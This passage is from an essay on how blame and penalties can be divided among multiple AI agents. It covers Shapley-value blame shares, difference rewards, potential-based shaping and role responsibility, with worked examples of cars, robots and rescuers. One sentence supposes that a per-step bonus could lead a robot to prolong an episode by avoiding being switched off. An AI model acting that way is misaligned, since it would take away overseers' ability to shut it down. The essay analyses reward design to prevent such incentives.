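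The alternative also has to be reasonable. A driver who gives up his car at gunpoint could have refused, but he isn't responsible for the robbery the thief then uses it in. An AI agent's designer has to decide which alternatives count as reasonable, much as the designer of a side-effect penalty has to choose a baseline.

Under these conditions, there can be harms for which nobody is responsible. In Pettit's example, three workers vote separately on whether a danger is serious, whether a safety device would work, and whether they can bear the pay cut that would fund it. Each question gets two votes in favour, so the pay cut goes ahead, even though each worker opposes it because they reject one of the three claims. Braham and van Hees conclude that who is responsible depends on whether it is acceptable to vote insincerely. If it is, all three workers are responsible, since each could have voted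 no on every question; otherwise, none of them is.

In another of their examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had a choice that would have made it less likely. But a Shapley division that compares what happened with the best the two could have done together would charge each of them 1/2. Here the aim of charging for every harm conflicts with the aim of charging only those who had a better option. The charge seems unfair as blame for this failure, though it would give the friends a reason to settle on a place next time.

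Braham and van Hees also decline to say how much responsibility each person has. They note that some philosophers think it makes no sense to divide moral responsibility into shares of a fixed sum. A designer could use their conditions to decide which agents to penalize, but would need another way to set the size of each penalty.

### From group blame to individual shares

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, begin with an example of 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish whatever he does, so each overfishes, and the fish die. An earlier definition, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, bases a person's blame on how much he believed he could change the probability of the outcome, and what he would have had to give up to do so. That definition gives each fisherman a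 degree of blame close to 0, even though the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the blame of groups first. They compare what happened with each alternative that a group could have brought about by coordinating, for example by imposing a fine for overfishing. An alternative gives the group a degree of blame of

$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - c}{N}$$

where $\delta$ is the amount by which it would have reduced the probability of the harm, $c$ is the extra cost to the group, and $N$ is a number that sets how heavily cost counts. The group's degree is the highest value that any available alternative yields. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is very costly and the group has little blame. If they could easily have agreed on an effective fine, it has a lot.

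Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms for dividing the group's blame among its members. The first two are efficiency and anonymity (which they call symmetry). The third, strong monotonicity, requires that if an agent adds at least as much blame to every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first is at least as large. Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three.

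The null-player property follows from these axioms. If no group had any blame, the agents' shares would be equal and add up to 0, so each would be 0. An agent that adds no blame to any group in the actual situation makes the same contributions there as in this hypothetical one. By strong monotonicity, its share must be the same in both, so its actual share is also 0.

This is a stronger argument for the Shapley value than the reason Baier and colleagues give for choosing it, which is that it is familiar and canonical. Someone who rejects the Shapley value as a measure of blame has to say which of the three axioms is wrong. Whether a penalty has to satisfy the axioms is a separate question, and the requirement to treat like agents alike needs its own defence when the aim is to change behaviour.

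The axioms also guarantee less than they may seem to. In a second example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise these chances by pressuring one another. Given her beliefs and costs, the whole committee's degree of blame is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073. If the cost of changing her vote is 500 instead of 2,000, her degree rises to about 0.120 while the committee's stays the same. A member with the original beliefs and costs who voted yes still has a degree of about 0.022, presumably because she could have pressured the others more.

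The shares add up to the committee's blame, which can be well below the harm. They do so only if the calculation uses the same beliefs and costs for every agent. If a designer judged each agent by its own beliefs, the charges might not add up to anything meaningful, and an agent could lower its charge by failing to learn what it could have prevented. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the calculation to use the beliefs an agent ought to have had instead, as we do when we blame a drunk driver who thought it was safe to drive.

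Some philosophers reject efficiency. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient is responsible for a definite fraction of it. The joint attack on Hugging Face may have been like this. The Shapley value would still assign each agent a number, but that number might not measure anything about the agent.

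The law gives mixed support to fair shares. Ferey and Dehez, whose work Friedenberg and Halpern describe, applied the Shapley value to cases in which the damage from one person's act depends on what others did earlier, and found that the results fit some past court decisions. But under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers, who must then try to recover part of it from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think this rule reflects more than blame. If so, courts already decide whom to charge separately from what share each person deserves, and a designer of penalties could do the same.

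### Two cars at a snowy junction

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib, uses a Shapley share as the penalty in the agents' payoffs. In its main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and crash unless at least one stops. When braking, car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6.

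To find the responsibility of a group of agents $A$, the method assumes that the group keeps the strategies it actually used and that everyone else does whatever makes the harm least likely. The probability of the harm under these assumptions is $v(A)$. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value in the game defined by $v$.

Suppose neither car brakes. Then $v$ is 1 for the two cars together, since a crash is certain. It is 0.6 for car 1 alone, because car 2 would brake and fail to stop with that probability, and 0.2 for car 2 alone. For the empty group both cars brake, and the probability that both fail to stop is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The degrees are therefore

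$$D_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.2) = 0.64$$

$$D_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.6) = 0.24$$

Car 1 has the higher degree because it had the better chance of stopping. If car 2 had perfect brakes, the same definition would give car 2 a degree of 0.6 and car 1 a degree of 0.4, although neither car would have behaved differently.

The degrees add up to 0.88 rather than 1. The remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash that the cars could not have avoided even if both had braked, and the method assigns it to neither car. Mu and Najib call the 0.88 the attributable value. In their example, a vehicle will certainly arrive late if it turns left and will arrive late with probability 0.2 if it turns right, so if it turns left, it can be responsible for at most 0.8 of the lateness.

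Under this method, a tiny risk of brake failure only reduces the amount to be shared, whereas under the strategic notion it excuses a reckless driver. The degree of responsibility depends on the agents' strategies and not on how chance events turn out, so an agent that takes a risk has the same degree whether or not it is lucky. In this example, a car that brakes has a degree of 0 whatever the other car does, so it can avoid the penalty by braking.

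Mu and Najib prove that their degree satisfies efficiency (the degrees add up to the attributable value), symmetry and the null-player property. They also claim three results about what happens when the description of the harm becomes wider:

- Monotonicity: if one outcome implies another that is avoidable, an agent's degree for the second is at least as high as for the first.
- Sub-additivity: an agent's degree for "one outcome or the other" is never more than the sum of its degrees for each.
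- Exact additivity: the two sides are equal if the outcomes cannot happen together and some strategy makes it less than certain that either will happen.

All three have counterexamples. For monotonicity, suppose one robot breaks a vase and another breaks a lamp, and each could easily have avoided it. The first robot's degree for "the vase is broken" is 1. Its degree for the wider outcome "something is broken" is only 1/2, because either robot's act alone was enough to cause that.

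For sub-additivity, suppose a robot has to move a vase and a lamp, and each trip has an independent 1/2 chance of a fall that breaks whatever the robot is carrying. It makes two trips when it could have carried both objects at once. Each object has a 1/2 chance of breaking either way, so the robot's degree for each is 0. But two trips raise the chance that at least one object breaks from 1/2 to 3/4, so its degree for that outcome is 1/4.

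Degrees of responsibility do not always add up exactly. Suppose a car has to turn left, with a 0.9 chance of scraping a fence, or right, with a 0.9 chance of scraping a gate. If it turns left, its degree of responsibility is 0.9 for scraping the fence and 0 for scraping the gate. Its degree for scraping either one is 0 rather than the sum, 0.9, because turning right would have been no better.

A designer who uses the degree as a penalty must therefore describe the harm carefully. A single penalty for "something is broken" would halve the penalty for the robot that broke the vase just because another robot broke a lamp. Separate penalties for the two objects would avoid this, but would miss the extra risk from making two trips. Braham and van Hees find a related difficulty with responsibility in general. They prove that if no individual can dictate the outcome, a procedure can ensure that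 every feature of the outcome has someone responsible for it only if different people can be responsible for different features.

### From verdict to incentive

To turn the degree into an incentive, Mu and Najib define agent $i$'s utility under the joint strategy $\sigma$ as

$$u_i(\sigma) = \text{payoff}_i(\sigma) - \lambda \cdot D_i(\sigma)$$

where the first term is the agent's expected reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of responsibility against it. In the junction example, each car wants to reach its destination quickly but would now also lose something by contributing to the risk of a crash.

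The paper's definitions let us calculate whether this charge is the right size, though the paper does not test this. Suppose that a crash does 1 unit of harm, all of it to other people, so the penalty is the cars' only reason to avoid it. Suppose also that $\lambda = 1$ and that neither car is braking at first. If car 1 alone brakes, the probability of a crash falls by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2, but car 1's charge falls by only 0.64. If car 2 alone brakes, the probability falls by 0.4, but car 2's charge falls by only 0.24. If car 2 would gain 0.3 from driving on, that is more than the 0.24 it would save by braking, so it drives on, although this adds 0.4 to the probability of a crash.

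If driving on is also worth 0.7 to car 1, neither car will brake, whatever the other does, because car 1's charge is never more than 0.64. They are certain to crash, and together they gain 1 and cause 1 unit of harm. If either car had braked, the total gain would have exceeded the expected harm by 0.1.

The charges are too small because a Shapley value is an average. Car 1 raises the risk by 0.48 if car 2 brakes and by 0.8 if it doesn't, so car 1 is charged the average, 0.64. But car 2 isn't actually braking, so car 1's choice raises the risk by 0.8. Averaging makes the shares add up to the whole harm, 0.88. If each car were charged for its actual effect, the charges would add up to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is more than the whole harm.

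A defender of fair shares can reply that the designer should raise $\lambda$. This works in the case just described, where a $\lambda$ of 1.1 raises car 1's charge to just over 0.7, so car 1 brakes if car 2 drives on. But no single value makes both cars' charges match the effect when neither brakes, because $\lambda$ would have to be 1.25 for car 1 and about 1.67 for car 2. Choosing the higher value would make car 1's charge too high.

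| Car that drives on | The other car | Added crash risk | Charge, λ = 1 | Charge, λ = 5/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | drives on | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Car 1 | brakes | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Car 2 | drives on | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Car 2 | brakes | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Giving each car its own $\lambda$ wouldn't solve the problem either. When the other car brakes, a $\lambda$ of 1 is exactly right, and any higher value makes the charge too large. For example, if $\lambda = 5/3$, car 2 is braking, and driving on is worth 0.6 to car 1, then car 1 will brake to avoid a charge of 0.80, even though driving on would add only 0.48 to the expected harm.

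How much this matters depends on how much caution interferes with the agent's task. If braking loses a few seconds and a crash could kill someone, a designer may set $\lambda$ very high and accept some unnecessary stops. The errors would add up where caution interferes more, as it would for warehouse robots that stopped whenever another robot came near. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove a more general result, that no rule for assigning blame can meet a certain set of fairness and incentive conditions at once.

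## The view that only the effect on future conduct counts

On this view, only a penalty's effect on later conduct can justify it, so a designer would choose the penalty that makes each car brake when it should. At the snowy junction, the designer instead divided the harm fairly and used the shares as penalties, which were the wrong size to work as incentives. Penalties chosen for their effect might add up to more or less than the harm, and two cars that did the same thing might receive different penalties, but on this view neither is an objection.

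Philosophers debated the same claim about human blame long before AI agents existed. Some but not all of their objections also apply to penalties for agents.

### Blame as a means of influence

The philosopher Moritz Schlick argued in *Problems of Ethics* (1930) that punishment is a way of shaping motives. Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will* that Schlick thought revenge could not justify punishment in a civilised society. Punishment should keep the offender from repeating the act and others from copying it. On his view, asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish. That is the person in whom the decisive causes came together, "the one upon whom the motive must have acted", rather than the earliest cause, such as the offender's upbringing, which nobody can measure or reach any more. This explains why we accept some excuses. If a robber threatens a clerk into opening a safe, we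 blame the robber, because we want to change the robber's behaviour. We hesitate to punish people with serious mental impairments because threats and promises would not alter what they do.

J. J. C. Smart held a similar view in *Free Will, Praise and Blame* (1961). His example is a schoolboy, Tommy, who has not done his homework. The threat of punishment may get Tommy to work if he is lazy, but threatening or blaming him is pointless if he can't do the work. Smart separated this kind of blame from grading. We can call somebody's work poor, as we might call an apple poor, without holding anyone responsible for it.

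C. A. Campbell objected in 1951 that punishment changes the behaviour of animals too, but we don't hold a dog morally responsible. He added that courts take an offender's bad upbringing into account, which makes sense if they are judging blame but is hard to explain if they care only about results. Bonicalzi finds the point about animals unpersuasive as a reply to Schlick, who asked where the causes of an act came together, not just whom a punishment could influence.

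Schlick and Smart's view is harder to defend when the person punished did nothing wrong. Suppose a sheriff can stop a deadly riot by framing an innocent man, and nobody will find out. If only the effects count, he apparently should. The philosopher F. H. Bradley, whom *Ethics of Punishment* quotes, called punishment for any reason other than desert "a crying injustice". He did allow that once desert gives us the right to punish someone, we may adjust the punishment for the good of society or of the offender.

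P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), objected instead to the kind of reason that Schlick and Smart gave. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Resentment and gratitude are responses to the good or ill will people show us, and Strawson thought that blame belongs with them. He contrasted them with an "objective attitude", in which we see a person as something to manage, cure or train. To defend blame only by its usefulness is to take the objective attitude towards everybody, and Strawson called this "a one-eyed utilitarianism". He accepted that blame regulates behaviour, and that we may have good reason to drop a practice that does not work. But he thought that our practices also express our attitudes, and that the whole framework of such attitudes comes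 with human society and needs no outside justification.

Manuel Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), and Victoria McGeer, in several essays from the following years, reply by separating the reason for having a practice of blame from the reason for blaming a particular person. The practice is justified because, over time, it makes people better at noticing moral reasons and acting on them. Whether to blame a particular person depends on standards within the practice, namely whether he did wrong and whether he was able to recognise and respond to the reasons against it. Those standards don't allow the sheriff to appeal to the riot. The standards themselves have good effects, since people who might be blamed whatever they did would learn little from blame. McGeer also argues that blame improves people partly because they take it as a sincere demand.

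Strawson's objection has little force against a penalty in training, because a designer who subtracts a number from a robot's reward doesn't resent the robot or pretend to. The objection matters more if the same number goes into an accident report, where an injured worker may read it as a judgement of fault. The problem of punishing the innocent also changes. A penalty probably can't wrong a warehouse robot, but penalizing the robot for something it didn't do may still teach it the wrong lesson.

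The reply by Vargas and McGeer suits training well. An agent learns from regularities over many episodes, so a designer has to choose a rule for its overall effects and apply it consistently, even in episodes where a different penalty would have helped more. That rule could turn out to be a fair division of blame, but the designer would have chosen it for its results, and at the junction those results were poor.

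### Parfit's miners

Dividing a total into shares can also mislead someone who wants to do the most good. Parfit (1984) shows this in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift and save them all. I could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could go elsewhere and save ten other people on my own.

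If I join and the fifth person comes too, five of us save a hundred lives, and my share is twenty. That is more than the ten I could save elsewhere, so if I count shares, I will join, and those ten people will die needlessly. Parfit calls this way of counting the Share-of-the-Total View, and it is the first of the five mistakes he identifies.

Subtracting whatever my joining takes from the others' shares fixes this case but not a second one. In the first case, each of the other four would have a share of 25 without me and has 20 with me. My joining reduces their shares by 20 in all, which cancels my own share of 20, so I should save the ten. In the second case, only four people can reach the platform, I am one of them, and I could save fifty others instead. My share is 25, which is less than 50, yet if I leave, a hundred people die. I also have to count the 75 that my joining adds to the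 shares of the other three.

| How I count the good I do by joining | First mission (10 lives elsewhere) | Second mission (50 lives elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|
| My share of the total | 20: join (wrong) | 25: leave (wrong) |
| My share, minus what I take from others' shares | 0: leave (right) | 25: leave (wrong) |
| My share, plus or minus every change in others' shares | 0: leave (right) | 100: join (right) |

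The two repairs remove the idea of a share entirely. The last row is the number of lives saved if I join minus the number saved if I don't, which is the difference reward applied to a benefit. In the second mission, each of the four rescuers gets credit for a hundred lives, four hundred in all. Parfit sees no objection to this, since each rescuer does save a hundred people with the help of the others. The newsletter post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives a more everyday example. If two of three judges vote for a debater, she and those two judges each made the difference to the same victory.

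The Shapley value gives the same figures as the first row, because the rescuers are interchangeable. So a robot that used its Shapley share to measure what it could achieve would make the wrong choice in both missions.

Relying on the difference alone repeats the second mistake Parfit describes, which is to judge an act only by its own effects. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither makes a difference given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act by itself harms no one. The difference reward is calculated for one act at a time, so X and Y receive no penalty, just as three robots received none for blocking a corridor that any two of them would have blocked.

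To apply this answer, we need to know who belongs to the set, which Parfit defines as the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves another person's life by doing something that has the unavoidable side effect of killing the man at once and painlessly. The definition sensibly includes only X, because X alone could have prevented the death. Without the word "smallest", the group could include X, Y and Fred Astaire, since the man would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

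There isn't always a single smallest group whose members could have stopped the rescue by staying away. If five people stand on the miners' platform and four would have been enough, any two of them form such a group, which makes ten groups. Parfit notes that such a case needs a further claim. Baier and colleagues' causal notion accepts all ten groups and uses the Shapley value, which gives each rescuer 1/5. That is a reasonable description of who did what, but a rescuer who used it to decide whether to join would again be counting a share of twenty lives.

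Sets of acts also matter when agents need to coordinate. Suppose two robots can both use the east aisle, which is adequate, or both use the west aisle, which is better, but will collide at a crossing if they choose differently. If both are using the east aisle, either would make things worse by switching alone, though they would do better by switching together. Parfit would have each robot ask whether it belongs to a group that could do better, and persuade the group if it can. Penalizing each robot for its own effect, with the other's conduct held fixed, gives neither a reason to switch.

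### The part of a penalty that changes nothing

The advice to count the difference one makes has a formal counterpart, which also shows how much freedom a designer has. Write $\pi_i$ for agent $i$'s policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions) and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. Let $r_i$ be the agent's expected task reward and $P_i$ its expected penalty. Now add to the penalty any term $c_i$ that depends only on the others' policies, and compare two policies $a$ and $b$ that agent $i$ might adopt:

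$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = r_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \beta P_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

$$u'_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \beta c_i(\pi_{-i})$$

$$u'_i(a, \pi_{-i}) - u'_i(b, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(b, \pi_{-i})$$

The added term is the same under $a$ and $b$, so it cancels, and the agent ranks its policies as before, whatever the others do. Since this holds for every agent, the equilibria don't change. But the term can be any size, positive or negative, and the designer can choose a different one for each agent, so the incentives don't determine the sum of the penalties. In the coin game, a penalty equal to an agent's forward responsibility consisted only of such a term, so it had no effect.

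The simplest way to get the incentives right is to charge every agent for the whole harm. The difference reward is that charge minus the harm under the agent's baseline, which depends only on the others, so the two charges must produce the same choices. For car 1 at the snowy junction, with braking as the baseline and a crash counting as 1 unit of harm, the expected charges are:

| Car 2 | Charge to car 1 | If car 1 drives on | If car 1 brakes | Saved by braking |
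|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | whole harm | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| drives on | difference reward | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| brakes | whole harm | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| brakes | difference reward | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |

The last column equals the crash risk that car 1 adds by driving on, which no single weight could achieve with Shapley shares. Suppose again that driving on is worth 0.7 to car 1 and 0.3 to car 2. Under Shapley charges, neither car braked. Now, if car 2 drives on, car 1 brakes because it saves 0.80 and gives up only 0.7. Car 2 keeps driving because braking too would save it only 0.08. It is also stable for car 2 to brake and car 1 to drive on. Either arrangement is the best outcome the two cars can reach. If both drive on, the difference rewards add up to 1.2 and charges for the whole harm add up to 2, but these totals don't change either car's choice.

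David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer built a method for designing groups of learning agents on this principle. They call a system "factored" if a change in one agent's behaviour raises that agent's own utility exactly when it raises the utility of the whole. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form of such a utility as the global utility minus any term that does not depend on the agent's own move. Every utility of this form is factored, the paper notes, so the designer can compute the subtracted term by replacing the agent's action with any fixed default.

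That last point makes the choice of baseline less important. Once designers have settled what counts as harm, a robot's best choice is the same whether they compare its conduct with parking, braking or an average of its possible actions. The "Aristocrat" utility uses the average. The earlier question is harder to avoid when the baseline also defines the harm, as it does in relative reachability.

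Wolpert and Tumer introduced the subtraction to help agents learn. If a hundred robots share a building and each is penalized for every breakage in it, one robot's penalty depends mostly on the other 99. Suppose each of those independently has an even chance of causing a breakage with a penalty of 1 in each episode. The penalty from their breakages then has a standard deviation of about 5, while the robot's own choice to go around a vase changes its penalty by 1. The robot would need about 200 episodes of each choice before the average difference was twice its standard error. The difference reward cancels the others' breakages, so one episode of each choice would be enough. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer describe this as removing noise and leaving the signal of how the agent affects the whole.

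*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* measured the effect in a simulation where many agents each choose a night of the week to visit a bar that is best when neither empty nor crowded. Agents that all received the global reward reached the best arrangement, but they took 1,250 simulated weeks when only one night counted and 6,500 when all nights counted equally. Agents with the "wonderful life" reward, a form of difference reward, were about five times faster in the first setting and more than thirty times faster in the second. In these small and rather old simulations, the added term made learning much faster but did not change the final result.

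Subtraction cannot remove all the noise when the effect of one agent's act depends on what the others do. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, it is in general impossible to give every agent a utility that is factored and also depends only on its own moves.

### Charging for changes in a score

A designer can also add a term that does depend on the agent's conduct, as long as it cancels over the episode. This is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 to help agents whose rewards are rare. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and at every step the agent receives or pays the discounted change in the score:

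$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change the score of the state it started in. If the final state has a score of zero, the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) makes the same point about a single decision, where shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$ and so doesn't affect which action is best.

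The result is quite general. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends it to scores that depend on the history of states, not just the current one. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that shaping preserves the equilibria when several agents act together, and *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this holds whether or not the other agents also receive shaping. *PGPO* (2026) adapts shaping to AI agents that work through tasks over many turns, using it to estimate which steps deserve credit.

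Forward responsibility could serve as the score, recomputed as events unfold. Take the four bystanders at the road accident, where any three can save everyone, and charge bystander 4 for each change in her forward value (with $\gamma = 1$):

| Event | Bystander 4's forward value afterwards | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4 | – |
| Bystander 1 helps | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Bystander 2 walks past | 1/2 | 1/6 |
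| Bystander 3 helps | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bystander 4 helps or walks past | 0 | −1 |

Her charges rise as the last victim comes to depend on her, and they are fully refunded once she has acted, because she then has no power left over the outcome. The total is −1/4 whether she helps or not, so the charges give her no incentive to help. This problem is not specific to the example. A side-effect penalty is supposed to change what the agent does, but potential-based shaping can't, so an agent that would have broken the vase for its task reward will still break it.

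Shaping could at most help an agent learn sooner to respond to some other penalty for the harm itself. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that how fast an agent learns depends on the choice of score. Forward responsibility looks like a poor choice because it falls to zero after a bystander's only decision, whatever she decides. The number of victims still without help would be better because it falls only when somebody helps.

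The guarantee can also fail when the final score depends on how the episode ends. If the designer sets that score to 1 when a victim dies and 0 otherwise, Bystander 4's total is 3/4 after a death and −1/4 if everyone lives. This gives her a reason to help, because the designer has in effect added an ordinary penalty of 1 for the death. Scores that depend on the agent's action as well as the state can also change which policy is best, unless the agent corrects for them when it chooses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one solution, which is to reduce the shaping reward to zero by the end of training.

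### When the level matters after all

The invariance argument assumes that the agent can't avoid the added term. Suppose the other robots in a building cause 2 units of harm every day whatever robot A does, and A's task is worth 1. If A is penalized for all of the harm on days when it works and for none on days when it declines the task, it will decline, even though its work would have done no harm. A difference reward with declining the task as the baseline gives A a penalty of 0, so A works. When an agent or its owner can opt out, the size of the penalty has to reflect how much harm the agent adds by taking part.

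A constant penalty at every step creates a similar problem if the agent can end the episode. Suppose a robot can deliver a shelf carefully in 20 steps for a reward of 10, or dump it after 5 steps for a reward of 8. Without a penalty, it prefers the careful delivery. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, the careful delivery is worth 6 and dumping the shelf is worth 7, so it prefers to dump the shelf. A constant bonus would instead give the robot a reason to prolong the episode, perhaps by avoiding being switched off.

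The agent must also be unable to influence the term. The derivation holds the others' policies fixed, but their actions may still respond to what the agent does. One set of wheels would ruin the wet floor, so a robot crossing alone would receive a penalty of 1. Suppose it first signals to a second robot, which then crosses. If the designer treats that crossing as given, the floor is ruined in the comparison too, and the first robot can cross without a penalty. The designer should instead compare the outcome with a world in which the first robot sent no signal. Wolpert and Tumer's theory accordingly resets everything the agent influences, which they call its effect set. In the bar simulation, resetting the agent's own later choices was enough. When a robot shares a corridor with people, the designer has to estimate how they would have behaved without the robot.

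Even a correct comparison rewards an agent for stopping others from causing harm. If A keeps B from breaking a vase, A's difference is −1, which amounts to a bonus. Whether this bonus is desirable depends on how harm is defined. It is useful when an agent protects a vase or a bystander helps at an accident, but if the measure wrongly counts a human's lunch as harm, it also rewards the agent for taking the sushi off the belt to stop the human from eating it. The designer could remove the bonus by setting all negative charges to zero, but the bystander would then have nothing to gain by helping.

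A designer also has to decide whether to penalise an agent when it takes a risk or when harm results. If a manoeuvre has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, a penalty of 1 for each attempt and a penalty of 1,000 for each accident are the same on average, so an agent that maximises its expected reward will treat them alike. Parfit similarly argues that a tiny chance of a great harm should count at its full expected value, as when a nuclear engineer considers a one-in-a-million failure that could kill a million people. The two penalties are equivalent only if accidents are attributed to the agent without bias. If investigators trace only half of such accidents to the agent, its expected penalty falls to 0.5 per attempt, and the designer would have to double the penalty for the accidents they do trace. Penalising risk avoids that problem but requires a good estimate of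 the probability, and an error in that estimate biases the penalty in the same way. The agent also learns faster when it is penalised for risk, because an agent penalised only for accidents will get through about a third of its runs of 1,000 attempts without any penalty.

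## The view that responsibility is a duty assigned in advance

A penalty chosen for its effect still applies only after an agent acts. A designer can also assign duties to agents beforehand. If one of two robots has the job of keeping the corridor clear, both can plan around that before either moves a shelf.

### Having a job to do

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this kind of responsibility in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He imagined a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, got drunk every night, and was responsible for the loss of his ship. Hart called the duties that came with the captain's post his role responsibility. The captain had these duties from the moment he took command, whether or not the ship was lost.

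Robert Goodin, in "Responsibilities" (1986), analysed such a responsibility as a duty to see to it that something happens. The holder can choose the means, but must make sure that a process is under way to produce the result, check on it from time to time, and replace it if it stops working. A robot responsible for a corridor could move the shelves itself or ask another robot to move them. If the other robot breaks down, the first still has a duty to get the shelves moved.

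The political theorist Iris Marion Young was concerned with harms that nobody has the job of preventing. In "Responsibility and Global Justice" (2006), she discusses garment factories with terrible working conditions. Shoppers, retailers and governments all contribute to these conditions, mostly by doing ordinary and legal things. Looking for a culprit tends to excuse everyone else. On her social connection model, everyone who contributes to such a harm shares a duty to change the process that causes it, and they can fulfil this duty only by acting together. How much each should do depends on their power and privilege, among other things. Young doesn't think that anyone's contribution can be isolated and measured.

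Neelke Doorn compared three ways of assigning responsibility in "Responsibility Ascriptions in Technology Development and Engineering" (2012), using the development of a new sewage treatment technology as her case. A merit-based approach assigns responsibility to people who deserve blame, in order to be fair to those held responsible. A rights-based approach assigns it in order to protect or compensate people who might be harmed. A consequentialist approach assigns it to whoever will produce the best results by having it. Doorn found the consequentialist approach the most powerful for engineering, but thought fairness should still count, perhaps through the procedure people use to agree on their duties.

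If a responsibility is a job, somebody must have it and be able to do it. A designer can check whether a group is able to do it by working out whether the group has a strategy that avoids the harm, as in the game trees. When a job is assigned to a group, it is easy to overlook that no particular member has it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap", in which a group is responsible but no individual member bears any of the responsibility. The instruction "The robots must keep the corridor clear" leaves a similar gap until it is settled which robot moves which shelf.

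### Covering the whole task

When a designer divides blame for a blocked corridor, the sum condition requires the shares to add up to exactly the harm. Duties have to meet a similar condition. Suppose a task needs an amount $w$ of some action, and agent $i$ has a duty to supply $c_i$ of it. The duties cover the task if

$$\sum_i c_i \ge w$$

If the duties assigned to the agents add up to too little, the harm will still happen even when every agent does its duty. Assigning too much may waste some of the agents' effort, but the task gets done.

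Shares can also add up to 1 without covering the task. The four bystanders at the road accident each had a forward value of 1/4, but three victims can't be divided equally among four helpers. A workable assignment would give bystanders 1, 2 and 3 one victim each.

That assignment has no backup. If each bystander does their duty with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all three victims survive with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. If all four bystanders instead have a duty to help any victim they find without help, any three of them are enough, and the probability rises to about 0.95. When the first three help, the extra duty requires nothing of the fourth.

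*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* also favors assigning too much responsibility over too little, to prevent agents from "dodging", that is, using some calculation to avoid responsibility that they intuitively have. It also questions whether shares of responsibility should add up. Some authors set each country's responsibility to act on climate change in proportion to its population or national income, so the shares of any two countries can be added together. But if two people shoot a third at the same moment, each may be more than half as responsible as a lone shooter would be.

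### Half a manoeuvre each

Robots that share a space have to divide the duty to avoid collisions many times a second. In *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008), Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha explain that two robots will sway from side to side if each treats the other as an object that will keep moving as it is. On that basis, each robot computes a "velocity obstacle", the set of its own velocities that would lead to a collision, and chooses a velocity outside that set.

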